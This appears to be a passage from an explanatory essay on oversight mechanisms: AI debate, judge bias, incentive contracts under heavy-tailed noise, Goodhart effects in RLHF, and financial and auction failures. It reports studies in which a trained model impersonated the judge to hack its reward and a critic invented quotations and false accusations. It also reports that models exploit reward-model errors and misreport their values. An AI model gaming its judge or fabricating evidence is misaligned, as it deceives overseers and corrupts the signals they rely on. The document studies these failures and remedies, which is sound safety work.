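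Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking for verdicts. This supports Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that only small or robust arguments can be trusted. Newer protocols stop a liar from winning with an obfuscated argument, but they can't confirm a true claim if every available argument for it is long and fragile.

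### Random error and systematic bias in judges

The theorems allow for an inconsistent judge, but they still define the right answer by her judgement. Whether her mistakes matter depends on their pattern.

Suppose first that she reverses the correct verdict at random with probability *q*. A debater who would win with probability *w* before a perfect judge now wins with probability

*q* + (1 − 2*q*)*w*

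As long as *q* is below one half, this rises with *w*, so random error weakens the training signal but doesn't change which strategy is best. Adding judges and taking a majority vote also reduces error. If each of three judges errs independently 10 per cent of the time, the majority errs 2.8 per cent of the time.

A judge's systematic bias can change which debating strategy is best. Suppose a judge always gets the same 1 per cent of possible final steps wrong. Random checks would rarely find these steps, but a debater who knows them can steer every argument to one, and asking the judge again produces the same mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left this case as an open problem in their work on doubly-efficient debate.

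Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured one such bias in 369 people. Each person read one of 68 AI-written debates about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or an early framing meant to stick in the reader's mind. These rhetorical devices moved verdicts toward the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

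If the honest side would win 55 per cent of plain debates, a shift of that size against it would reduce its share to 46 per cent, and the dishonest side would win more often. The study probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because it included only debates in which the device had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. It also gave the device to only one side. If both sides used it, the shifts might cancel out, but training would then reward both for rhetoric.

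Debate can still help people who start out wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not raise it. Even after reading the debate, judges were wrong more than four times in ten.

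Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Using a jury of judges may reduce bias if the jurors have different biases. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' human groups from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no group method significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model jury scored 89.61 per cent and the best single model scored 89.55 per cent, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

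### What happens when debaters train against a judge

Most of these experiments used debaters that were not trained to win. Training debaters to win makes judging harder, because it reinforces whatever persuades the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having an opponent reduces *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward instead of doing the task.

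The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong and received the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that trained on them.

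The baseline soon learned to hack the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and by 60 per cent of the way through training almost all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7 per cent. The baseline peaked at 72.6 per cent and training on correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between them. Sustaining accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because without known answers a developer can't tell when to stop training.

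This is good evidence that debate training helps on problems of this kind, but it doesn't test the equilibrium claim. The debate consisted of a solution and one critique, with none of the recursive steps in the theorems. When Kenton and colleagues pitted versions of the solver and critic from nearby stages of training against each other, win rates became fairly stable after about 40 per cent of training, with no clear cycles. This stability is consistent with an equilibrium, but it shows only that neither player was still improving. A direct test would freeze one debater and train new opponents against it to see whether any could gain by lying.

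The critic's behaviour is evidence against the original hope that both debaters would tell the truth. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Giving the solver a second turn recovered much of the lost accuracy, although the solver also began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

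The main result also depended on a word limit, which the theorems don't include. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless designers restrict them.

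A final experiment used the correct answers to train only the critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. But when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, so a debater that can find the truth may still struggle to convince a judge of it.

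## Can rare extreme outcomes defeat an incentive scheme?

The solver and critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiments earned rewards from a judge that made mistakes. Any scheme that rewards or punishes an agent for a measured result has a similar weakness, because the measurement includes luck and error as well as the agent's conduct. How well some schemes work depends heavily on how often that luck or error is extreme, and designers have very little data about extremes.

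### A severe penalty for very bad results

Suppose an agent chooses how much effort *e* to put into a task, and the designer sees only the result *x* = *e* + ε, where ε is noise. The agent prefers less effort, so the designer has to reward good results or punish bad ones. But if the agent dislikes risk, the designer also has to compensate it for pay that depends partly on luck. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*, and it normally forces a compromise between strong incentives and low risk for the agent.

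James Mirrlees found in the 1970s that this compromise can disappear, a result later published in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999). *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (Stole 1993) gives the version for Gaussian noise and unlimited punishments. The designer pays a fixed wage unless the result falls below a very low threshold, and imposes a severe penalty if it does. By lowering the threshold and raising the penalty, she can get as close as she likes to the outcome she would achieve if she could see the agent's effort.

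To see why, suppose the threshold is *k* below the expected result, with everything measured in standard deviations of the noise. Let *P* be the penalty, *F* the probability that noise alone pushes the result below the threshold, and *f* the density of the noise at that point. The expected penalty is *PF*. A little extra effort lowers the probability of punishment at the rate *f*, so the incentive is *Pf*. The expected penalty per unit of incentive is therefore *F*/*f*.

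For Gaussian noise with density φ,

*F* = ∫φ(*u*) d*u* < ∫(*u*/*k*)φ(*u*) d*u* = φ(*k*)/*k*

where both integrals run from *k* to infinity. The inequality holds because *u*/*k* is greater than 1 throughout that range. The cost *F*/*f* is therefore less than 1/*k*, and it shrinks toward zero as the threshold moves down.

Other distributions behave differently. The table compares three with the same variance. The Laplace distribution's tails shrink exponentially, while those of a Student *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom shrink more slowly, in proportion to the inverse cube of the distance from the mean.

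| Noise | Cost at 2 standard deviations | Cost at 5 | Cost at 10 | Chance of punishing a blameless agent at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Laplace | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Student *t* | 0.80 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1 in 620 |

With the threshold five standard deviations below the expected result, a blameless agent is punished about 5,600 times as often under the *t* distribution as under the Gaussian. Lowering the threshold further reduces the expected punishment per unit of incentive under Gaussian noise but increases it under the *t*. Under the *t*, the expected punishment per unit of incentive is lowest, at 0.54, when the threshold is only about two-thirds of a standard deviation below the expected result, and a blameless agent is then punished 17 per cent of the time.

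Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, explains Mirrlees's result in terms of evidence. Suppose low effort reduces the average outcome by one standard deviation. Under Gaussian noise, an outcome ten standard deviations below the high-effort average is about 13,000 times as likely after low effort as after high effort, so the designer can be nearly certain that an agent she punishes made little effort. Under the *t* distribution, the same outcome is only 1.5 times as likely after low effort. It then mostly reflects bad luck, and punishing it does little to encourage effort.

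### What a small error in the tail does

Few designers with plenty of data would mistake *t* noise for Gaussian noise, but a much smaller error is enough to ruin the scheme. If the noise is Gaussian, a penalty triggered at five standard deviations must be about 670,000 to provide one unit of incentive. Suppose the noise is instead Gaussian 99 per cent of the time and follows the *t* distribution otherwise. No event's probability changes by more than one percentage point, yet the expected penalty rises from 0.19 to 11. An agent would refuse this contract if it could. Otherwise, it would face more than seven times the intended incentive and might become far too cautious.

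The earlier general bound, that an agent with a mistaken belief loses at most 2*d*, does not apply here because it assumes payoffs between 0 and 1. This penalty is hundreds of thousands of times larger.

Capping the penalty means giving up Mirrlees's near-zero expected penalty, but it keeps the scheme working even if the designer is badly wrong about the noise. With a cap of 100, the Gaussian calculation puts the threshold about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, with an expected penalty of 0.33. If the noise actually follows the *t* distribution, the expected penalty rises to 0.91 and the incentive falls by only 9 per cent.

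Human contracts usually limit the size of rewards and penalties already. Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, cite employees' limited wealth, minimum wages and social norms as reasons. For AI agents, a designer might have to impose the limit, because Bergemann and colleagues' peer-scoring scheme assumes that rewards and penalties can be as large as she likes.

Heavy tails also change the best contract. The standard formula makes pay rise with the *score*, which measures how strongly a result indicates extra effort. Under Gaussian noise, the score falls steadily as results get worse. Under the *t* distribution, it is lowest one standard deviation below the expected result, then rises back toward zero as results get worse still. The formula would therefore pay an agent more after a catastrophe than after a moderately bad result, and an agent that had caused a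 small accident could gain by turning it into a large one. Designers can prevent this by requiring that pay never fall as results improve.

The formula relies on the *first-order approach*, which checks only that the agent would not gain from a small change in effort. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, found that this approach works in a wide range of numerical examples once the agent's alternative to taking the job is good enough. The only exceptions had Student *t* noise.

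Holmström calls Mirrlees's example extremely unrealistic because the agent in it controls only the average result and learns nothing along the way. This objection is unrelated to tails. A salesperson, by contrast, can see her progress toward a monthly target and may hold back sales once she has reached it or can no longer reach it. Paying her the same amount for every unit sold removes this temptation.

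### Training on an imperfect reward

In language model training, undeserved reward is a more common danger than undeserved punishment. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and further training raises the predicted reward of the language model's answers. The measured reward *U* is the answer's true value *V* plus an error *X*.

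*Goodhart's law* is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the law's strength depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure. They distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

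Developers commonly guard against these errors by penalising the trained model for departing from the original one. The usual measure of departure is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the trained model gives answer *x* with probability *P*(*x*) and the original gives it with probability *Q*(*x*), then

KL = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

The KL divergence between the trained model and the original is zero if the two behave identically. If the trained model always gives an answer that the original gave once in a thousand times, the divergence is the natural log of 1,000, or about 6.9. The hope is that a model that stays close to the original will give answers that the reward model scores accurately.

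Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) prove that limiting a policy's KL divergence from the original model can fail completely. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which includes the *t*-distribution but not the Laplace. If error makes measured reward heavy-tailed while true value is light-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high measured reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence, yet their true value is no better than the original model's.

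The proof raises the probability of rewards above a high threshold *t* to *c*/*t*, for some fixed *c*. The average reward then rises by at least about *c*, because each of these rewards exceeds *t*. The KL divergence is at most about

(*c*/*t*) × log(1/Pr(*U* > *t*))

where Pr refers to the original model. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. With a Gaussian tail, it grows like *t*²/2, so the divergence increases without limit.

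For example, suppose the original model's rewards follow the Student *t* distribution from the earlier table, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and take *c* = 1.

| Threshold | Share of the trained model's answers above it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.5 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.0019 |

If rewards were Gaussian, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 1.5²/2, or about 1.1. If true value is Gaussian, the same formula shows that a divergence of 0.0019 can raise it by at most 6 per cent of its standard deviation, so nearly all the measured gain in the last row is error.

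Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit if error and true value are independent, both are light-tailed, and true value has no upper bound. When both are Gaussian with equal variances, half of every gain in measured reward is a gain in true value.

### Picking the highest-scoring answers

Tails also matter without a KL penalty, when a developer generates many answers and keeps those that score above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that if the scoring errors are independent of true value and have a heavy enough tail compared with that of true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the kept answers back to the average for all the answers. In the table below, true value is Gaussian and the error is independent of it, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

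| Answers kept | Average true value, Gaussian error | Average true value, Student *t* error | Share of answers kept, Student *t* error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward above 0 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1 in 2 |
| Reward above 2 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1 in 16 |
| Reward above 4 | 2.21 | 0.99 | 1 in 200 |
| Reward above 6 | 3.15 | 0.56 | 1 in 900 |
| Reward above 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 | 1 in 4,500 |

The heavy-tailed error does no harm up to a threshold of 2, so a developer who tested only mild selection would not detect the problem. Above that threshold, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from an excellent answer.

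### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly Gaussian. The Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, also looked roughly Gaussian, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

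They also searched for strings that Starling would score too highly. A policy that used the best one they found 1 per cent of the time would raise average reward by only about 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13. The theorem describes the reverse, an enormous gain in reward at a small KL divergence. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and both reward models are now old.

Training can also exploit only the answers it samples. In the last row of the KL table, the original model would produce an answer with a reward above 10,000 only about once in five trillion answers, so ordinary training would almost certainly never find one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

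Training can create heavy tails that sampling from the original model would miss. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to attack a reward model directly with strings of tokens, including nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail. Scores from the attacked reward model kept rising, while scores from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

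In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues artificially made rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This preserved the ranking of answers, but during training under a KL penalty, the scores from a stronger evaluator again rose and then collapsed. The experiment shows that heavy tails can cause this failure, but not that ordinary reward models have them.

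### Light tails are not enough

Developers have seen true performance fall under heavy optimisation, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest this happens because errors depend on true value. In one of their examples, the error is Gaussian for mediocre answers and zero for very good and very bad ones. It averages zero at every level of true value, yet the highest scores all go to mediocre answers.

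Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this dependence. Let true value and error be jointly Gaussian with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. For high thresholds *m*, the average true value of answers scoring above *m* is approximately

*m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

If true value varies more than the error does, expected true value always rises with the threshold *m*. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this result benign, although the correlation between score and true value among the selected answers falls to zero. If the error varies more, even Gaussian errors can do harm. For example, with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, expected true value falls by a quarter of a point for each point added to the threshold.

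The result is worse in their heavy-tailed example, where true value averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and large errors occur mostly when true value is low. Choosing answers that score above 100 reduces average true value to about 0.0001 in one version and 0.000001 in another. The error has a lighter tail in the second version, so a designer cannot judge the danger from that tail alone.

### Bounded rewards and other remedies

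The simplest response to the theorem about KL divergence is to limit the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes subtracting a reference answer's reward from an answer's reward and passing the difference through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of *d* can raise the expected reward by at most √(*d*/2), so a divergence of 0.0019 can raise it by only about 0.03.

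This protects training on average reward but doesn't affect selection, because the curve preserves the ranking of answers. A developer who keeps the top 1 in 4,500 still keeps the same ones. The curve also shrinks the differences between real extremes. An answer that scores 5 below the reference gets 0.007 and one that scores 50 below gets practically zero, so a model has almost no reason to avoid the much worse one. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge gains and losses if its developer limited its rewards.

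Zhang and colleagues keep the same reward but change the penalty to *Rényi divergence*. KL divergence averages the logarithm of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over the trained model's answers. Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few enormous ratios make it large. For the three policies in the KL table, the order-2 divergence is 6.2, 8.5 and 10.8, rising where KL divergence falls. For any reward with a finite standard deviation σ, an order-2 divergence of *D* limits the gain to σ√(e^*D* − 1), or 0.32σ when *D* is 0.1.

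In both experiments, the independent scores levelled off under Rényi penalties instead of collapsing. Part of this improvement may come from a stronger penalty, because Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence and the researchers gave both the same weight. The bound also applies only to measured reward, so it prevents a runaway score but does not ensure that true value improves.

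Another approach is pessimism about uncertain rewards. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace a single predicted reward with a distribution and use

−β log E[e^(−*r*/β)]

where *r* is the uncertain reward and β is the weight on the KL penalty. With β = 1, an answer with a 1 per cent chance of earning 1,000, and otherwise nothing, has an average reward of 10 but a pessimistic one of only 0.01. This removes the attraction of rare, huge rewards. But a 1 per cent chance of −1,000 counts as about −995, almost as if it were certain, so the result depends heavily on the estimated lower tail. A reward model that is confidently wrong also gets no correction.

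*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward regions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward, and reports better results than with a KL penalty. The reward model tended to be more accurate in those regions. The method also stopped models from hacking an AI judge in mathematics tasks.

Developers can also stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule in simulated environments. In every case, the rule prevented the true reward from falling, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the measured and true rewards were close. Developers need to know what the errors are like to choose a less cautious stopping point. In the selection example, a developer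 who wrongly believed the error was Gaussian would keep raising the threshold past 2. At a threshold of 10, they would expect an average true value of 5.10 but get 0.31.

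## Have real mechanisms failed because of convenient assumptions?

Before 2008, banks and rating agencies made a mistake much like that of a developer who assumes errors are Gaussian when they are heavy-tailed. Their models priced securities and measured risk, so they weren't mechanisms themselves, but people built mechanisms on them in the form of contracts and rules. Some investors could buy only securities with a top rating, and international banking rules let a bank hold half as much capital against those securities as against other investment-grade ones.

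### Mortgage ratings

Issuers pooled loans and sold claims on the pool, called *tranches*, which absorbed losses in a fixed order. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives an example with two bonds that each have a 10 per cent chance of default. The junior tranche takes the first loss, so the senior tranche fails only if both bonds default. The chance of that is 1 per cent if the defaults are independent and 10 per cent if the bonds always default together. A rating for the senior tranche therefore depends on how closely defaults are linked, and the market for risky "subprime" mortgages was too new to offer much evidence of that.

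The *Gaussian copula*, which Li (2000) applied to credit in *On Default Correlation*, reduces that link to a single number, ρ. In a simple version, each loan has a hidden score

√ρ × *M* + √(1 − ρ) × *Z*

where *M* is the state of the economy, which all the loans share, and *Z* is the loan's own luck. Both are Gaussian. A loan defaults if its score falls below a cut-off that matches its probability of default, *p*. In a very large pool, the probability that more than a share *x* of the loans default is then

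Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(*x*)) / √ρ )

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below *z*. According to Coval and colleagues, the rating software of Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's used versions of this copula.

Suppose a senior tranche fails if more than 20 per cent of the loans default.

| Default probability of each loan | Correlation ρ | Copula | Probability that the senior tranche fails |
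|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | Gaussian | 0.4% |
| 7.5% | 0.1 | Gaussian | 2.1% |
| 5% | 0.3 | Gaussian | 4.3% |
| 5% | 0.1 | Student *t*, three degrees of freedom | 6.5% |

The *t* copula divides all the loans' scores by one shared random number, which occasionally makes every score extreme at once. The bell curve matters a great deal in this example, but so do the other two inputs. Coval and colleagues find severe fragility using only the Gaussian copula, so blaming the crisis on that one formula is too simple. They recommend accounting for uncertainty about the inputs. An agency that considered correlations of 0.1 and 0.3 equally likely would average the two results and get 2.3 per cent, about six times the figure for 0.1 alone, and would then award far fewer top ratings.

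Issuers magnified the errors by pooling the middle tranches of many deals and dividing the pool into new tranches. Coval and colleagues simulated this with bonds that had a 5 per cent chance of default over five years, and the new middle tranche earned a AAA rating. When they raised the chance of default to 7.5 per cent, the rating fell to the BBB range. At 10 per cent, the tranche lost half its expected payoff. The share of these deals that repackaged other structured securities rose from 2.6 per cent in 1998 to 55 per cent in 2006.

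Issuers also tailored their securities to the agencies' guidelines. An issuer earns more if a larger part of the pool is rated AAA, so it has a reason to make the senior tranche as large as the model allows. If the model underestimates the risk of some type of loan, loans of that type become profitable to include. The agency then receives the pools on which its model is most likely to be wrong. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) add that the deals were so uniform that any mistake in a rating model compounded across many of them.

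Twenty-seven of 30 AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 from pools of asset-backed securities fell to junk status. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

Convenient assumptions were only part of the cause. The issuer paid for the rating, and one analyst wrote of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The US Senate subcommittee report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* lists the agencies' drive for market share and pressure from investment banks alongside inaccurate models. Griffin and Tang found that one agency often rated more of a deal AAA than its own model supported. Benmelech and Dlugosz think issuers' shopping around for the best rating played a smaller part, since two or three agencies rated more than 80 per cent of tranches.

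Some modelling errors were unrelated to copulas. Fitch told investors on a call in March 2007 that its model assumed steadily rising house prices and would "break down completely" if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent a year for an extended period.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was hurt by its own bets. At the start of 1998, it held more than $120 billion of assets on less than $5 billion of its own capital. Many of its positions were bets that small price gaps between similar securities would close. In August, Russia defaulted on its debt, investors rushed to the safest securities, and the gaps widened at the same time.

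In *Risk Management Lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, Jorion (2000) calculates that the fund's August loss of about $1.7 billion was 8.3 times the monthly standard deviation implied by its own risk target. If returns were Gaussian, a loss that large would have a probability of about 1 in 20 quadrillion in any month. Jorion mainly criticises the fund for using the same recent price history to choose its positions and to measure their risk, which favoured positions whose danger happened not to show up in that history.

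Another explanation is crowding, meaning that other firms held similar positions and drove prices further down when they all had to sell. The fund's contracts made this worse by requiring it to post more collateral as its positions lost value. In September, 14 banks and brokers put $3.6 billion into the fund to prevent a sudden collapse. Other players' reactions can therefore magnify an error in the tail of a distribution, and no amount of data from calm periods would reveal this effect.

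### New Zealand's spectrum auctions

New Zealand's failure in 1990 involved a true mechanism with a strong guarantee. On the advice of the consultancy NERA, the government sold radio spectrum rights by second-price auction. *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (Milgrom, 2004) quotes two results from an article by the economist John McMillan. One firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000.

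The second case seems to be a national cellular band. The official results in Radio Spectrum Management's *Radio Frequency Tender 2* show that the phone company Telecom paid NZ$5,000 for it. BellSouth paid NZ$25.2 million for a neighbouring band of nearly the same width. After court action, the government offered Telecom's band again in 1993 with slightly different limits, and Radio Spectrum Management's *Tender 5 Results* give the new price as NZ$13 million.

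For a single licence, this result doesn't contradict Vickrey's theorem, which is about honest bidding, not revenue. The government needed competition to get a good price, and some lots had hardly any. In *Auction Design for the Real World*, McAfee blames the lack of a reserve price, a minimum below which the seller won't sell. With a reserve of NZ$3 million, the firm that bid NZ$7 million would have paid NZ$3 million, and it would still have had no reason to bid less than the licence was worth to it.

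It is less clear how much the country lost. Milgrom reports revenue of NZ$36 million, compared with the consultants' forecast of NZ$250 million, but the forecast may have been too high. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, finds that, after adjusting for demographic differences, the cellular prices were very similar to those in later American auctions.

A different assumption failed when the government sold seven nearly identical television licences in separate, simultaneous auctions. This design works well only if a licence is worth the same to a bidder whatever else it wins. A bidder that wanted just one licence had to guess which one to bid on, because if it bid its full value on two, it might have to pay for both.

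| Winner | Licence | Price paid (thousands of NZ$) | Winning bid (thousands of NZ$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Network TV | 1 | 401 | 2,371 |
| Sky Network TV | 2 | 401 | 2,273 |
| Sky Network TV | 3 | 401 | 2,273 |
| Sky Network TV | 5 | 401 | 1,121 |
| United Christian Broadcast | 7 | 401 | 685 |
| BCL | 4 | 200 | 255 |
| Totalisator Agency Board | 6 | 100 | 401 |

The Totalisator Agency Board bid NZ$401,000 on each of six licences and won one. McAfee points out that the same bid would have won licence 4, the only one the Board didn't bid on. Milgrom concludes that the bidders couldn't guess one another's behaviour and that the allocation was probably inefficient. Bidding honestly was a dominant strategy in each auction taken alone, but not across all seven. A designer who proves a guarantee for one task at a time could make the same mistake with an AI agent that works on several related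 tasks.

The government switched to first-price auctions, which hid the winners' profits from the public but didn't solve either problem. A bidder that expects no serious rival in a first-price auction bids very little. According to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*, from 1996 the country used auctions in which bidding on all lots stayed open over many rounds. Bidders could watch prices and move to cheaper lots instead of guessing.

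Market power remained a separate problem. Before the sales, NERA had warned the government in a report that a market alone wouldn't stop dominant suppliers from hoarding spectrum, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *Radiocommunications History in New Zealand*.

An Australian auction of satellite television licences failed because its designers did not account for bidders withdrawing their bids. The government required no deposits, so bidders could submit many bids and withdraw the highest ones at no cost. The price of one licence fell from A$212 million to A$117 million, and the price of another fell from A$177 million to A$77 million.

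### Fines for lying

The earlier scheme in which a seller can challenge a buyer's lie about quality is a *subgame-perfect mechanism*, which works only if each side expects the other to play rationally at every later stage. Its collapse under tiny doubts illustrates a general result. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) proved that if such a mechanism achieves a goal that no mechanism could achieve in ordinary Nash equilibrium, some arbitrarily small doubts about the facts will create an extra equilibrium with a bad outcome.

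In the laboratory, these mechanisms often fail even when there is no uncertainty about the facts. In a 2018 experiment by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, both sides knew exactly what the good was worth, but many buyers still lied. These buyers thought their partners might not respond rationally, so they expected to gain by lying. A little uncertainty about the good's value made lying more common and more persistent.

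*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) identifies retaliation as another cause. In the earlier example, after a justified challenge, the buyer has paid his fine and may buy for 55 a product worth 60 to him. Refusing costs him only 5, but in the usual version of the mechanism, instead of receiving the buyer's fine, the seller then pays an equal fine herself.

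With a fine of 200, a seller who challenges the buyer's lie gets 255 if he accepts and loses 200 if he refuses, while staying silent earns her 20. She expects to gain by challenging only if she thinks the chance of refusal is below about 52 per cent. A larger fine doesn't help, because it lowers this limit toward 50 per cent and gives the buyer more to resent. When Fehr and colleagues redesigned the mechanism to account for people's wish to retaliate, most participants told the truth.

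An AI agent may have no urge to retaliate, although a model trained on human writing could imitate one. Doubt about a partner's rationality is more likely to carry over to AI agents, since language models predict other players poorly in simple games. A designer could remove doubt about whether an agent will retaliate by programming its response to a challenge in advance, but only if the other agents could verify the program.

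### Misreporting when honesty is best

People misreport even in some mechanisms that don't require them to have beliefs about anyone else. Many countries assign students or doctors to places by *deferred acceptance*, in which honesty is a dominant strategy for applicants. Each applicant submits a ranking, and the algorithm applies to her first choice on her behalf. Each programme provisionally holds the best applicants it has received so far and rejects the rest, and the algorithm then applies to each rejected applicant's next choice. Since a programme can drop a weaker applicant later, an applicant can rank an unlikely first choice without hurting her chance at her second.

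*The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, 2021) studied admissions to graduate psychology programmes in Israel. Applicants could rank the same programme with and without a stipend, which carried no obligations. Roughly a fifth of the relevant applicants ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one. Such choices are hard to explain as true preferences.

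Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave a paid matching task to 1,714 American medical students who had just taken part in a real match of this kind, and 23 per cent misreported their preferences (*An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*).

These mistakes often do little harm to the people who make them. In Israel, they were more common among weaker applicants, who had less chance of a stipend anyway. But an analyst who treated the rankings as true preferences would wrongly conclude that many applicants would rather not have a stipend. Such wrong conclusions may be the more serious problem for AI oversight, because an overseer uses an agent's reports to learn what it wants or can do.

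AI models can fail this way too. The smaller Llama model in the earlier auction experiment bid its exact value only once in 30 trials. But a developer can run the same model through thousands of trial matches in which its preferences are known and see how it reports them, while a university sees each applicant only once.

### Yahoo's reserve prices

A convenient distribution worked well for the search engine Yahoo. Advertisers bid for places beside its search results, and before the change Yahoo used the same reserve price, 10 cents a click, for every keyword. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2011), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, assumed that advertisers' values followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the values are Gaussian. They fitted one to the bids for each keyword and calculated the best reserve from the formula

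*r* = (1 − *F*(*r*)) / *f*(*r*)

where *F*(*r*) is the probability that a value is below *r*, and *f* is the density. The seller's own value is zero in this version. At that price, the extra revenue from charging slightly more exactly balances the risk of selling nothing.

The experiment covered more than 450,000 keywords, with a randomly chosen control group that kept the old reserve. Yahoo moved the other reserves only part of the way from 10 cents to the calculated prices. Revenue rose substantially, as the theory predicted. Because it had a control group, the experiment is much better evidence of cause than the history of any single auction or crisis. It shows that the assumption of lognormal values was good enough for choosing a price, but not that the values were lognormal.

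A simple case explains why the assumption didn't need to be exact. Suppose two bidders have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, in a second-price auction. With a reserve of *r*, the seller's average revenue is

1/3 + *r*² − (4/3)*r*³

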